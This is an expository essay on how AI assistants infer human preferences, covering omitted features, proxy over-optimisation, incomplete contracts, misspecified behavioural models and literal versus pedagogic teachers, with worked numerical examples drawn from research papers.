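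Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features. This is good advice for features that somebody has thought of, but it would not have helped the woman who is afraid of take-offs unless a designer had considered that fear. Work in robotics still has this limit. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) observes that the usual way of learning rewards is effective when the right features are available, but assumes that someone has specified them before deployment. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot asks about features that earlier teaching left unclear, but it too starts from a given set of candidates. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, detect unclear features by measuring how widely they vary across a person's demonstrations, which a robot can do only for features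 it already has.

### What a hidden feature does to the visible weights

In the simulation, R got the proportions between its visible weights right because Milli and colleagues drew every feature independently. A hidden feature then adds scatter to H's orders, but the scatter is unrelated to the visible features, so it doesn't push R's estimate towards any one of them. The estimated weights all shrink by the same factor, exactly for normally distributed features and only approximately for many others. All of R's eventual loss comes from omitting the hidden feature.

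In real life, features tend to come in bundles. Suppose R sees two features of a hotel, cheapness and central location, and H also cares about quiet, which R has no feature for. If central hotels are noisy, H's orders will make it look as though she dislikes central hotels. R learns her weight on location plus a share of her weight on quiet:

learned weight on location ∝ (weight on location) + (weight on quiet) × c

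Here c is the average change in quiet that goes with one extra unit of central location. Econometricians call this omitted-variable bias.

Suppose H chooses between two hotels on every trip. The hotels differ on each feature by a standard normal amount, and cheapness is unrelated to the other two features. H gives a weight of 1 to cheapness, 1 to location and 1.5 to quiet. In the city she usually visits, c is −0.8. The weights R learns are then proportional to 1 for cheapness and 1 + 1.5 × (−0.8) = −0.2 for location. R concludes that she slightly prefers to be out of the centre, although she likes being central as much as she likes saving money.

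Now suppose she starts travelling to another city, where traffic is banned from the centre and quiet is unrelated to location. The table gives the average reward per trip, relative to choosing between the two hotels by coin toss.

| Who or what chooses | Usual city | New city |
|---|---|---|
| H, who sees all three features and never errs | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| R, with the weights it learned in the usual city | 0.41 | 0.31 |
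| R, with H's true weights on cheapness and location | 0.23 | 0.56 |

In the usual city, the distorted weights work much better for H than her true ones would, because they let location stand in for the noise that R cannot see. In the new city, R loses about 0.51 a trip compared with obeying her. About half of this loss comes from leaving out quiet, and the other half from the distorted weight on location. Orders from the new city will gradually correct the distortion, but if R treats all her orders as evidence about one fixed θ, the old orders will keep biasing its estimate toward the distorted weights.

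An R that cannot represent a feature H cares about can do fairly well for a long time and then get worse when circumstances change, even if H's preferences stay the same. The simulation by Milli and colleagues could not have shown this, because none of its features were correlated.

### Pushing hard on an incomplete objective

In the order-following game, R ignores the hidden features, so they come out at their average value, not below it. But in many real decisions, visible and hidden features compete for the same money, time or attention, so the more R devotes to the visible features, the less is left for the hidden ones.

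*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this case. A person's utility increases with each of L attributes of the world. The robot receives a proxy objective that increases with some of these attributes and omits at least one. A resource constraint limits which combinations of attributes are feasible, and each attribute has a minimum value. The robot increases the proxy step by step until it can increase it no further.

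Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute outside the proxy ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

Their illustration is a system that recommends content. It has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may sum to at most 100. The proxy contains only the first two, which are easier to measure. Suppose that the floor is zero and the system starts with little revenue and engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being. If it treats the attributes within each pair alike, it passes through these states:

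| State | Proxy (first two attributes) | True utility (all four) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74) | 12 | 19.5 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Raising the proxy also raises the person's utility until the state reaches (5, 5, 5, 5), which is the best state for her. After that, the proxy rises from 10 to 14.1 while her utility falls from 20 to 14.1, leaving her worse off than when she started. Most of this loss comes late. Raising the proxy from 10 to 12 lowers her utility by about half a point, but the last 0.14 increase lowers it by nearly two points.

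Their main theorem gives conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. For every level of utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level must form a bounded set. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction makes the world either infeasible or very bad. If this condition is met, fully optimising any increasing proxy that leaves something out can bring the person's utility down to any given level or below, provided the floor on the attributes is low enough. The condition is met if utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, increasing any attribute always uses resources at or above some minimum rate, and the utility gained per unit of resources falls towards zero as an attribute grows.

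Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the recommender as an instance of this theorem, but strictly it isn't one. The theorem assumes that lowering an attribute always frees resources. When resource use depends on the square of an attribute, lowering the attribute below zero uses more resources, so the system stops at zero and the loss is limited.

A smaller example does meet the conditions. It has two attributes, x and y, whose sum can be at most 0, and utility is 2 − e^(−x) − e^(−y). The proxy is x alone. At x = −1 and y = 1, utility is about −1.1. Raising x to 0 forces y down to 0 and increases utility to its maximum of 0. Raising x further to 1 forces y down to −1, and utility returns to about −1.1. Utility is about −18 at x = 3 and about −146 at x = 5, and it keeps falling until y reaches its floor.

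Without diminishing returns, the result can be different. If utility were x + y, the robot could trade y for x forever without making the person worse off.

### How far the conditions hold in practice

Although the theorem is about a fixed objective, learning does not by itself exempt R from it. An assistant that learns can change its estimate of θ, but if Θ has no parameter for an attribute, every θ the assistant could settle on gives it a proxy that omits that attribute.

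It can do so in another way, though. The theorem requires the proxy to increase with every attribute in it, which is natural if a designer has written down a list of good things. An R that learns from orders may instead give a negative weight to something H likes, as it did in the hotel example. The learned weights then roughly account for the harm to the hidden attribute. This offers some protection as long as R stays within the range of choices it learned from, but a powerful optimiser is likely to leave that range because the options that score highest on a proxy tend to be unusual.

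Competition for resources seems common. Travel budgets, evenings and screens are all limited, so more of one thing usually means less of another. Diminishing returns are common too. Hadfield-Menell argues that the conditions are fairly general and that this fits how often over-optimisation happens in practice.

Two other assumptions, full optimisation and a low floor, are more doubtful. A real assistant usually stops well short of the best score it could reach, and in the recommender example most of the damage happens close to that best score. This is less reassuring as optimisers improve. Hadfield-Menell describes the floor as standing for outside limits such as regulation or changes in user behaviour. Someone whose assistant keeps booking bad hotels can limit her loss by no longer using it, but this limit is much weaker if she cannot easily leave or does not notice what she is losing. Zhuang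 and Hadfield-Menell also show that a person who can keep revising the objective may avoid the loss altogether.

They offer no measurements of a deployed system, and the recommender's numbers are invented. They point to clickbait, misinformation and polarisation as signs of the same process, but such harms have several causes. Hadfield-Menell himself notes that the problems of online platforms go beyond algorithms, since even if someone defined better goals, companies would still have to adopt them. The theorem gives a good reason to expect hidden attributes to suffer when they compete with visible ones, but it is much weaker evidence that the losses will be enormous.

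### The parallel with incomplete contracts

Economists and legal scholars have studied a similar problem for decades. A contract tells an agent what the other party wants, but it nearly always leaves something out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The contract looks complete, but the parties probably did not intend the buyer to pay for rotten peas.

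Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list several reasons why contracts have gaps, and most of them also apply to reward functions. People cannot think of every circumstance, and working out more of them takes time and money. Some things matter but are too hard to describe or verify, just as some goals are too hard to turn into a reward with known techniques. People may also leave a gap on purpose, expecting to fill it when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine, predictable and largely unavoidable. Recent work on the dangers of misaligned objectives, such as *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), still draws on the economic literature about these gaps.

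Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when an employer can measure only some of an agent's tasks, strong rewards for those tasks draw effort away from the others. A fixed salary can therefore be better than paying teachers by test scores, which may lead them to neglect creative problem-solving to prepare pupils for the test. An assistant has no wages, so the nearest equivalent to the strength of a reward is how hard the assistant optimises. In the recommender example, a system that stopped at a proxy score of 12 would score 2.1 points lower on the proxy but leave the person 5.4 points better off.

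Hadfield-Menell also uses this result to explain why missing features do much more harm than extra ones. Extra features make everything H values harder to learn by a similar amount, whereas a missing feature makes one thing impossible to learn and leaves the rest easy. This explanation fits the recommender well but the order-following game less well, because in that game R has no effort to divert and the hidden features do not get worse on average. The simpler explanation, that Θ contains the truth when there are extra features but not when one is missing, fits both settings.

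Contracts between people rarely go as badly wrong as the theorem about proxies might suggest. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate why with a robot that earns reward for moving boxes across a room. If a vase of water appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward doesn't account for vases. A human mover whose contract doesn't cover vases would walk around it. She knows she might have to pay for the breakage or lose her job, and she would probably feel ashamed. Law and custom add implied terms to the contract, which both parties can rely on without listing them.

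They conjecture that any robust solution for AI will have to draw on outside norms in a similar way. Writing a fixed set of norms into the robot would not be enough, because what is acceptable depends on the situation. If the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients, breaking the vase is acceptable, unless perhaps the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it would stop them from recovering. For an assistant, the equivalent would be a Θ that includes what people around H generally expect, even if neither she nor the designer thought to mention it. That would help more with common concerns, such as wanting a quiet room, than with private ones, such as a fear of take-offs.

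## When the assistant is wrong about how preferences lead to behaviour

An assistant can have every feature it needs and still misread a person because it is wrong about how she chooses. Suppose that after every trip an airline offers H either a meal voucher she can use at once, worth 1 to her, or a lounge pass she can use three trips later, worth x. H's discount factor is 0.5 per trip, so a reward counts for half as much with each trip she has to wait. The pass is worth x/8 to her now, and she takes the voucher whenever x is below 8. The assistant, R, assumes that her discount factor is 0.9, which would make the pass worth 0.729x now. When she takes the voucher, R therefore concludes that x is below 1.37. She takes the voucher again after each of the next hundred trips, and R draws the same conclusion every time.

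If x is really 5, the mistake starts to harm her when R has to choose on her behalf. Given the choice between a lounge pass for today and a good meal worth 2, R buys the meal, and she loses 3.

More varied evidence may not help. Suppose the airline sometimes offers a pass for the next trip, or for the one after that. H takes it each time, because it is worth 2.5 to her now in the first case and 1.25 in the second. R concludes from the first choice that x is above 1.11, and from the second that it is above 1.23. Every choice she has made fits a value between 1.23 and 1.37, and R has never failed to predict her. Its estimate is therefore precise, but too low by a factor of nearly four. To expose the error, someone would have to offer her a choice without a delay, such as one between the pass and the good meal, both for today.

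Noise in H's choices doesn't correct R's error either. If H is noisily rational with β = 1, she takes the voucher over the three-trip pass 59% of the time. R's best-fit value for x from that offer alone is 0.86.

R mistakes H's impatience for a lack of interest in lounges, so it is wrong about the pass whether her impatience is a real preference or a weakness she regrets. If it is a weakness, R also misses a chance to help her. Someone who discounts by 0.9 per trip should take a pass that will be worth 5 in three trips, since it is worth 3.6 now.

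### A wrong guess about how careful she is

Some errors in the behavioural model do much less harm. Milli and colleagues proved that, in the order-following game, an R that uses the maximum likelihood estimate acts the same whichever positive β it assumes, because a wrong β only rescales its estimate of θ.

The assumed β can change what the Bayes-optimal R does, because it determines how much weight R gives H's behaviour relative to its prior. In the flight example, suppose R starts out 20% confident that H is hurried, and she then books one direct flight. With β = 1, R's confidence rises to 40% and it still sends her by bus. With β = 3, its confidence rises to 83% and it orders a taxi.

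The "optimal" R is optimal only if its model is right, so Milli and colleagues suggest that a cruder method may be safer. They also think their theorem may explain why maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning works well in simple environments. In their setting, this method amounts to maximum likelihood with β fixed at 1.

The theorem needs Θ to contain every rescaled version of the weights, and a designer can easily break this condition. Suppose R requires the weights on speed and cheapness to add up to 1. H's true weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and her β is 3, so she books the direct flight over the layover 77% of the time. R assumes β = 1. It cannot explain her consistency by making both weights larger, so it shifts weight towards speed and infers 0.8 and 0.2. It then prefers a taxi (speed 3, cheapness 0) to a shared shuttle (speed 2, cheapness 2), although the shuttle is worth 2.0 to her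 and the taxi only 1.8. If R only sees this choice of flights, the error is persistent.

### Which errors a behavioural model can tolerate

Skalse and Abate asked the same question about behavioural models in general. As before, f is the rule R assumes, g is the rule H really follows, and with unlimited data R settles on a reward function that would produce H's behaviour under f. They call f robust to g if every reward function R could settle on in this way is equivalent to H's true one. (They also require that f would get the right answer if it were correct, and that H never behaves in a way that f considers impossible.)

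They use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires the two reward functions to have the same optimal policies, where a policy is a rule for how to act in every state. The stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. An assistant needs the stronger one if it may have to use its second- or third-best policy.

| Model that R assumes | R finds the right optimal policies if | R ranks all policies correctly if |
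|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | H is exactly as assumed | No guarantee, even if H is perfectly rational |
| Boltzmann rationality | H's most likely action in every state is the best one | H is Boltzmann-rational, with any β |
| Maximal causal entropy | No simple description | H fits the model, with any weight on randomness |

A model that assumes perfect rationality allows no deviation from optimal behaviour. If H behaves suboptimally for one reward function but in a way that is still possible under the model, her behaviour is optimal for some other reward function, and R infers that one instead.

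The Boltzmann model does much better on the weaker standard. H's mistakes can follow any pattern, as long as the best action remains the most likely one. This covers carelessness, but not most of what people call biases. The thrifty woman who clicks on the top search result usually books the wrong flight, so she isn't covered. Neither is an H who usually takes the voucher when she would be better off with the pass.

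By the stronger standard, the Boltzmann model is robust only to a wrong β. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a reason to expect something similar of future models. Suppose a model's predictions vary continuously with the reward function but don't depend on its overall size. Then shrinking any reward function towards zero leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, so the model must predict the same behaviour for every reward function. A useful continuous model therefore has to respond to the size of rewards. If R gets that response wrong, it may still be right about what H cares about and misjudge only how much she cares.

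### A slightly wrong discount rate

Nobody can look up H's discount rate. Published estimates of how people discount vary widely. In standard models, people discount by a constant factor, but a large body of research suggests that real people don't. Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that a wrong rate can lead R to the wrong optimal policies. They left open how wrong those policies could be, so even a nearly correct rate may not lead to a nearly correct reward function.

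Their proof works by moving rewards around in time. Suppose H can go straight home, for a reward of 1, or go by way of a shop, for a reward of a on arrival and b one step later when she gets home. She discounts by 0.90, but R assumes 0.91. The shop is worth nothing to her, so a and b are both 0, and with β = 1 she goes straight home 73% of the time. Under R's assumption, any a and b with a + 0.91b = 0 will explain this, including a = 182 and b = −200. If R settled on that pair and then planned with her real discount rate, it would value the shop at 182 − 0.90 × 200 = 2 and send her there.

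R avoids this mistake if it keeps planning with 0.91 in the same surroundings, because it then sends her where she usually goes anyway. As with the lounge pass, R can reproduce the behaviour it learned from and still go wrong when it uses the inferred reward for something else. This is a serious limitation because people usually infer a reward function, instead of copying behaviour, in order to use it in new situations.

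A wrong belief about how the world works causes the same kind of trouble. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, give an example of people moving around a slippery grid. Anyone who tries to go right is equally likely to go straight right, up and right, or down and right. One person gains 3 from going straight right and nothing from the diagonals, while another loses 3 from going straight right and gains 3 from each diagonal. Both gain 1 on average by trying to go right, so both do. If R assumes the floor is dry, it infers that both like going straight right. If somebody then dries the floor, R will help the second person go straight right, which she dislikes.

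The 2024 paper measures the error in the inferred reward with a distance that ignores differences that don't affect how a reward function ranks policies. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and close to 0.5 for nearly all pairs. The paper proves that if R's discount rate or its model of how actions change the world is even slightly wrong, nothing can guarantee an error below 0.5. These theorems cover all three standard behavioural models, and probably almost any sensible model with a constant discount factor.

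The paper also considers small differences between H's real behaviour and R's model of it. For any continuous behavioural model, these can lead to an error of 1, the largest possible. Suppose H prefers direct flights by 0.01. With β = 1, she books them 50.25% of the time. If the layout of the booking page reduces that to 49.75%, R concludes that she prefers layovers, which is exactly backwards.

The harm here is small, because H loses only 0.01 on each flight. The later article on partial identifiability acknowledges that its version of the proof shows a problem only for rewards very close to zero, which may be unlikely. But requiring rewards to have a minimum size doesn't avoid the problem, because adding the same large bonus to every action makes the rewards bigger and still leaves H nearly indifferent between her options. Weak evidence of a preference also doesn't always mean that the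 preference is weak. If direct flights are worth a full point more to H but she is so distracted that her β is 0.01, she also books them 50.25% of the time, and she loses a hundred times as much if the assistant reverses that preference.

### When a better model of the person does help

These theorems describe what could happen, but H may never have the preferences that would cause it. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) also found a bad worst case, but argues that it is unlikely and that better models of people should usually lead to better inferences.

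They measure the error in R's model of H by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between her real behaviour and the model's prediction, and the error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between the estimated and true parameters. Their worst case applies whenever actions are continuous. For any set of observed actions and any limit on the model's error, there is a possible person for whom the model stays within that limit, but whose true θ is so far from R's estimate that the squared error is more than half the largest possible.

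The construction makes this person overvalue exactly the actions that R happened to see. In their example, H picks a number between 0 and 1, and prefers high numbers if θ is near 1 and low numbers if it is near 0. R sees her pick 1 and infers that θ is near 1. θ is actually near 0, but people with such a θ are a billion times more drawn to a tiny region around 1 than R's model allows. The region is so narrow that R's model hardly differs overall from the true one.

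Hong and colleagues point out that this person's quirk has to match the data. The quirk is also not much of a threat in the long run. Someone like this would rarely pick a number in the tiny region, so new observations would mostly come from elsewhere and move R towards the right answer. The construction shows that a particular set of observations can badly mislead R, but not that the error would persist.

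Their positive result is a bound on the average error over the sets of data that R might see:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the average divergence between H's real behaviour and R's model of it, in the states she visits. The number c measures how sharply the log-probability of each action curves downwards as θ changes, under both the real rule and the assumed one. Since the bound is on the squared error, D must fall to a quarter of its value to halve the bound on the error itself.

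The bound requires c to be above zero, a condition called strong log-concavity. Hong and colleagues explain that this roughly means that once an action has become less attractive as θ rises, it doesn't become attractive again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better will not make her choose vanilla. The condition fails in their simple example of a three-by-three grid, where going up is best if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

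The condition is more demanding than the chocolate example suggests. When a Boltzmann-rational person chooses between two options that differ by d on a single feature, the curvature is β²d²p(1 − p), where p is her probability of choosing the first option. The curvature is close to zero if the options are nearly the same or if she almost always makes the same choice. Strictly, a single state in which all her options are identical violates the condition. Skalse and Abate call the condition opaque and complain that the earlier paper leaves it mostly unexamined. They also object to the assumption that only one θ fits the data best, which they say is false in most real cases.

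The paper also bounds D for particular biases, but these bounds can be very loose. If two discount rates differ by Δ, the bound on D is

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × Δ / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ′)]

where γ and γ′ are the two rates. In the grid experiments, there are five actions, the reward at the goal is 3 and the standard discount rate is 0.98. If H's rate is 0.97, the formula allows D to be as high as 500. The unknown reward in these experiments lies between 1 and 4, so the squared error can never exceed 9, and the guarantee says nothing.

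### What the experiments found

The experiments are better evidence than the formula. Hong and colleagues built three 8-by-4 grids, each with a distant goal, a nearer stopping point worth 1, and patches of lava that trapped anyone who entered. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. R had all the information except the goal's value, which it chose from 64 candidates. It assumed H was noisily rational, but the simulated H either underestimated the risk of slipping or discounted the future too heavily.

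An overconfident H headed for the goal when the stopping point was more sensible, and an impatient H stopped early too often. In all three grids, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally as H's behaviour moved further from R's model, and a small divergence never led to a large error.

They then used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. After 10,000 observations of how the player flew, R had to infer which of 32 positions the pad was in. The same pattern appeared with simulated players who either misjudged the strength of their engines or had not finished learning the game.

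For a test closer to real life, the researchers had ten people play a simplified version and trained a program to imitate them. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As R's model of the player moved in steps from a near-expert towards the imitation program, R's estimate of the pad's position became steadily more accurate.

This is encouraging, but the tests were quite easy in two respects. R had only one number to infer each time, so it had few ways to explain H's behaviour wrongly. And in the last experiment, R's model moved directly towards the truth. A researcher who improves a model of a real person doesn't know where the truth is, and may fix one bias while leaving another that used to cancel it out.

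### Reconciling the two results

The two lines of work disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The theorems about discount rates allow H to have any reward function, including one that gives 182 at the shop and −200 at home. The grid experiments allow only the value of the goal to vary, so R can't explain H's behaviour with a reward function like that. Skalse and Abate themselves note that restricting the possible rewards can remove the problem. For example, if H cares about only one particular event, a wrong discount rate doesn't matter in their framework, because it doesn't affect which policies are best.

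The lounge pass also has only one unknown, and a small error in the discount rate is mostly harmless there. If H discounts by 0.89 and R assumes 0.90, R undervalues a pass three trips away by about 3%. But the error compounds with each step of delay, so for a reward a hundred steps away, R's estimate is only a third of the true value.

So a small Θ can keep R from making some very bad inferences, but it is also more likely to leave out something H cares about. Adding features makes that omission less likely, and the simulations of the order-following game support doing this, but it also gives R more ways to explain a bias as a preference. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards is not straightforward, since the true reward still has to be among them.

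Hong and colleagues' results seem the better guide to what will usually happen when an assistant has a modest list of well-chosen features and works in surroundings like those it learned in. The worst-case theorems become more relevant when R can consider almost any reward function, or when someone uses the inferred reward in a new setting. In either case, a good fit to H's behaviour doesn't show that R has found what she wants. Owain Evans and Jacob Steinhardt made this point in a 2017 essay on misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning. They argued that machine learning is good at predicting what it observes, but doesn't necessarily find the right values for things nobody observes, such as a person's preferences.

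### Options she never had

R also needs to know which options H had. Suppose H is hurried, but the direct flights on her route always sell out before she books. R sees the timetable but not the remaining seats, so it infers that she turned the direct flights down. Each layover she books makes R surer that she is thrifty, even though R has the right features and H chooses exactly as it assumes.

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan classify the ways in which the options R assumes H had can differ from the ones H really had. Some of these errors are harmless on average, while others lead R to infer the opposite of what it should.

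The case of a Boltzmann-rational H shows why the direction of the error matters. Her relative chances of choosing any two options don't depend on what else is available. So if R overlooks options that she rejected, it can treat her choice as one between the options it knows about. It learns less than it could have, but nothing false. But if R imagines options that she didn't have, it counts her failure to choose them as evidence that she dislikes them.

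A designer can prevent some of these mistakes by recording which flights were on sale, but it is harder to record which ones H considered. The woman who clicks on the top result chooses as if it were the only flight, even though she has a full page of them in front of her.

### Trying to learn the biases as well

Since any fixed behavioural model is likely to be wrong, one might leave it open and let R learn H's biases and her values together. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) that this fails without further assumptions, even if R has unlimited data. Their argument has five steps:

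1. The most that behaviour can reveal is H's policy, meaning what she would do in every situation.
2. Her policy results from a reward function and a "planner", which is whatever turns her reward function into behaviour. With a suitable planner, any reward function can produce any policy, so the policy alone rules nothing out.
3. R therefore needs some other reason to prefer one pair of planner and reward function over another. The natural candidate is simplicity, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair.
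4. Some absurd pairs are about as simple as the simplest pair that fits her policy.
5. The pair that people would recognise as the truth is probably more complex than these.

Three absurd pairs support the fourth step. In the first, H is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what she does. In the second, she wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless. The third reverses both halves of a sensible pair, so she hates everything she seems to like and always tries to get as little as possible of what she wants.

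The first two pairs are hardly longer to describe than the policy itself. No pair that fits can be much shorter than the policy, because adding a single instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", turns any such pair into a description of the policy. The reversed pair is only slightly longer than the sensible one it came from. R would repeat all of H's mistakes if it chose the first pair, have no reason to do anything in particular if it chose the second, and work against her if it chose the third.

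The fifth step is the least secure, because it rests on an informal argument. The true pair has to specify which of H's habits are mistakes, and her policy doesn't seem to contain that information. One could also object that "about as simple" holds only up to a constant that depends on the programming language, so a well-chosen language might make the sensible pair the shortest. But choosing that language means making an assumption about people, and if the assumption is wrong, no observed behaviour can correct it, since all of the pairs predict the same actions.

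Paul Christiano had made a similar case less formally in his essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines knowing how a person would act in any situation, and asks how to infer what she wants from that. A perfect prediction of her behaviour includes her mistakes, so an AI meant to do better than her needs some account of which actions are mistakes. He thinks this is the hard part, and that more data doesn't make it easy.

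R can, however, make some assumptions. People read each other's motives reasonably well, presumably because they assume a lot about each other. Even assuming only that H usually picks the better option rules out the reversed pair and the one in which she wants nothing. It doesn't rule out the H who only wants to do what she does, but a Θ made up of ordinary features would. R could also ask her, but it would then have to assume something about how her answers relate to what she wants.

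Shah and colleagues tested this reply in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). They replaced the fixed behavioural model with a neural network that learned how a simulated person planned. In one version, R was given her reward function on some tasks, so it could learn her biases there and use them to interpret her behaviour elsewhere. In the other, R began by assuming she was close to optimal, then adjusted its model of her planning and its estimate of her reward together.

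Learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but the network was only an approximate planner, and using it lost more accuracy than learning the biases gained. This is partly a limitation of the networks available in 2019, and better ones might reduce the loss. The method would still need one of the two starting assumptions.

If R does know H's bias, the bias can even be useful. Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan found in *Human Irrationality: Both Bad and Good for Reward Inference* (2021) that an irrational person can reveal more about her reward than a perfectly rational one, if R knows her type of irrationality. In the lounge pass example, a very patient traveller, who discounts by 0.99, takes the pass at a delay of one, two or three trips, so R learns only that it is worth more than 1.03. H takes it at a delay of two trips but not three. If R knows that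 she discounts by 0.5, it can work out that the pass is worth between 4 and 8, which is enough to get her into the lounge.

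## People who teach, learn or respond to the assistant

So far, H's choices have not depended on how R would interpret them. But in an assistance game she has a reason to teach R, so she may choose an action for the information it gives R. To interpret that action correctly, R has to know how she chooses actions to convey information. An R that only studies old booking records doesn't have this problem. An assistant may also have to know how its help changes what she does and, if she is still finding out what she likes, how she learns.

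### Literal and pedagogic humans

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) distinguishes between literal and pedagogic humans, and between literal and pedagogic robots. A literal human simply pursues what she wants, and a literal robot assumes that she does. A pedagogic human chooses actions that will teach the literal robot, and a pedagogic robot assumes that she is teaching.

In their example, a robot knows that walking on the pavement is allowed and has to work out from watching H take one walk whether walking on the grass is allowed too. If grass is allowed, a literal H is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic H always takes the grass to show the robot that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement.

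Suppose R starts with even odds that grass is forbidden, then sees H on the pavement. A literal robot raises the chance to two-thirds, but a pedagogic robot becomes certain, because a teacher who was allowed on the grass would have walked on it. If H was literal and took the pavement by chance, the pedagogic robot is certain of a rule that doesn't exist.

To put a price on this, let R earn 1 for treating the grass correctly, 0 for getting it wrong, and 0.8 for asking her first. The literal robot asks whenever it has seen H on the pavement, and the pedagogic robot never asks. Their average rewards are:

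| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Literal human | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Milli and Dragan proved that this order holds in any game where both players receive the same reward, although some of the values may be equal. Write U(H, R) for the average reward, H₀ and R₀ for the literal players, and H₁ and R₁ for the pedagogic ones. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

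The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁. The second holds because H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, which is what it means to teach R₀ successfully. The third holds because R₀ is the best response to H₀. H can be irrational in any way, as long as her teaching doesn't make things worse.

So treating a literal human as a teacher is never better than treating a teacher as literal. The literal robot also has the better worst case, 0.85 against 0.75 in the example. But each robot in the table beats the other by 0.10 with the kind of person it was designed for, so the pedagogic robot does better on average once more than half of people teach.

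Watching more walks may not correct the mistake. Suppose both robots allow for slips and expect H to be on the grass in 10% of her walks if it is forbidden. If it is allowed, the literal robot expects 50% and the pedagogic robot expects 90%. A literal H who is free to use the grass does so 40% of the time. That is closer to 10% than to 90%, so the pedagogic robot becomes increasingly certain that grass is forbidden, while the literal robot correctly concludes that it is allowed. The literal robot also reaches the right answer when it watches a teacher who takes the grass 90% of the time, since 90% is much closer to 50% than to 10%.

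### What happened with real teachers

Milli and Dragan tested the four pairings on data that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 online workers. The workers moved around a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three tile colours was either safe or deducted 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group knew that a learner would see their route and that the learner's points would be added to theirs. The second group visited more of the safe colours and often looped over safe tiles.

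As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with the literal group than the literal robot did with the teachers. The literal robot also did slightly better with the teachers than the pedagogic robot did, though that difference was not statistically significant. This was unexpected, and it didn't happen with simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly.

This happened partly because some of the teachers weren't really teaching. The pedagogic model described only 70% of the teachers better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate in that simulation, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

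A half-and-half mixture of the two models predicted the teachers' moves far better than either model alone, but using it didn't make the pedagogic robot's inferences any more accurate. Milli and Dragan point out that a model can be better at predicting behaviour and worse at inferring goals. This can happen because predicting behaviour includes predicting details that have nothing to do with what the person wants.

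Their numerical proof of this point is weaker than it looks. The more predictive model in the proof describes both types of person perfectly. It leads to worse inference only because R's prior gives the two types equal probability, when one is twice as common as the other. With the right prior, the more predictive model would also lead to better inference.

### A code that works if H uses it

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend the pedagogic robot, which they call pragmatic, arguing that people can steer it more easily. In their example, H and R each add one block to a stack of two. H wants either a low shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. A block scores 1 if placed correctly and −1 if misplaced.

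H goes first. If she wants the low shape, she has to put her block at the side, but if she wants the tall one, she can put it at the side or on top. Suppose R starts out 20% confident that she wants the low shape. When she puts her block at the side, the literal robot's confidence rises to only 33%, so it puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If she had put hers on top, it would have put its block at the side and also completed the tall shape, so she has no way to get the low one.

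The pragmatic robot takes a block at the side to mean "low" and a block on top to mean "tall", so she can get either one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that this kind of reasoning achieves the best possible reward if every goal has its own signal that H can send without losing any reward, and H is fully rational and uses the code.

They give no such guarantee for an H who doesn't use it. A literal H who wants the tall shape puts her block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot then completes the low shape. The average rewards, out of a possible 2, are:

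| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| H who uses the code | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Literal H | 1.6 | 1.2 |

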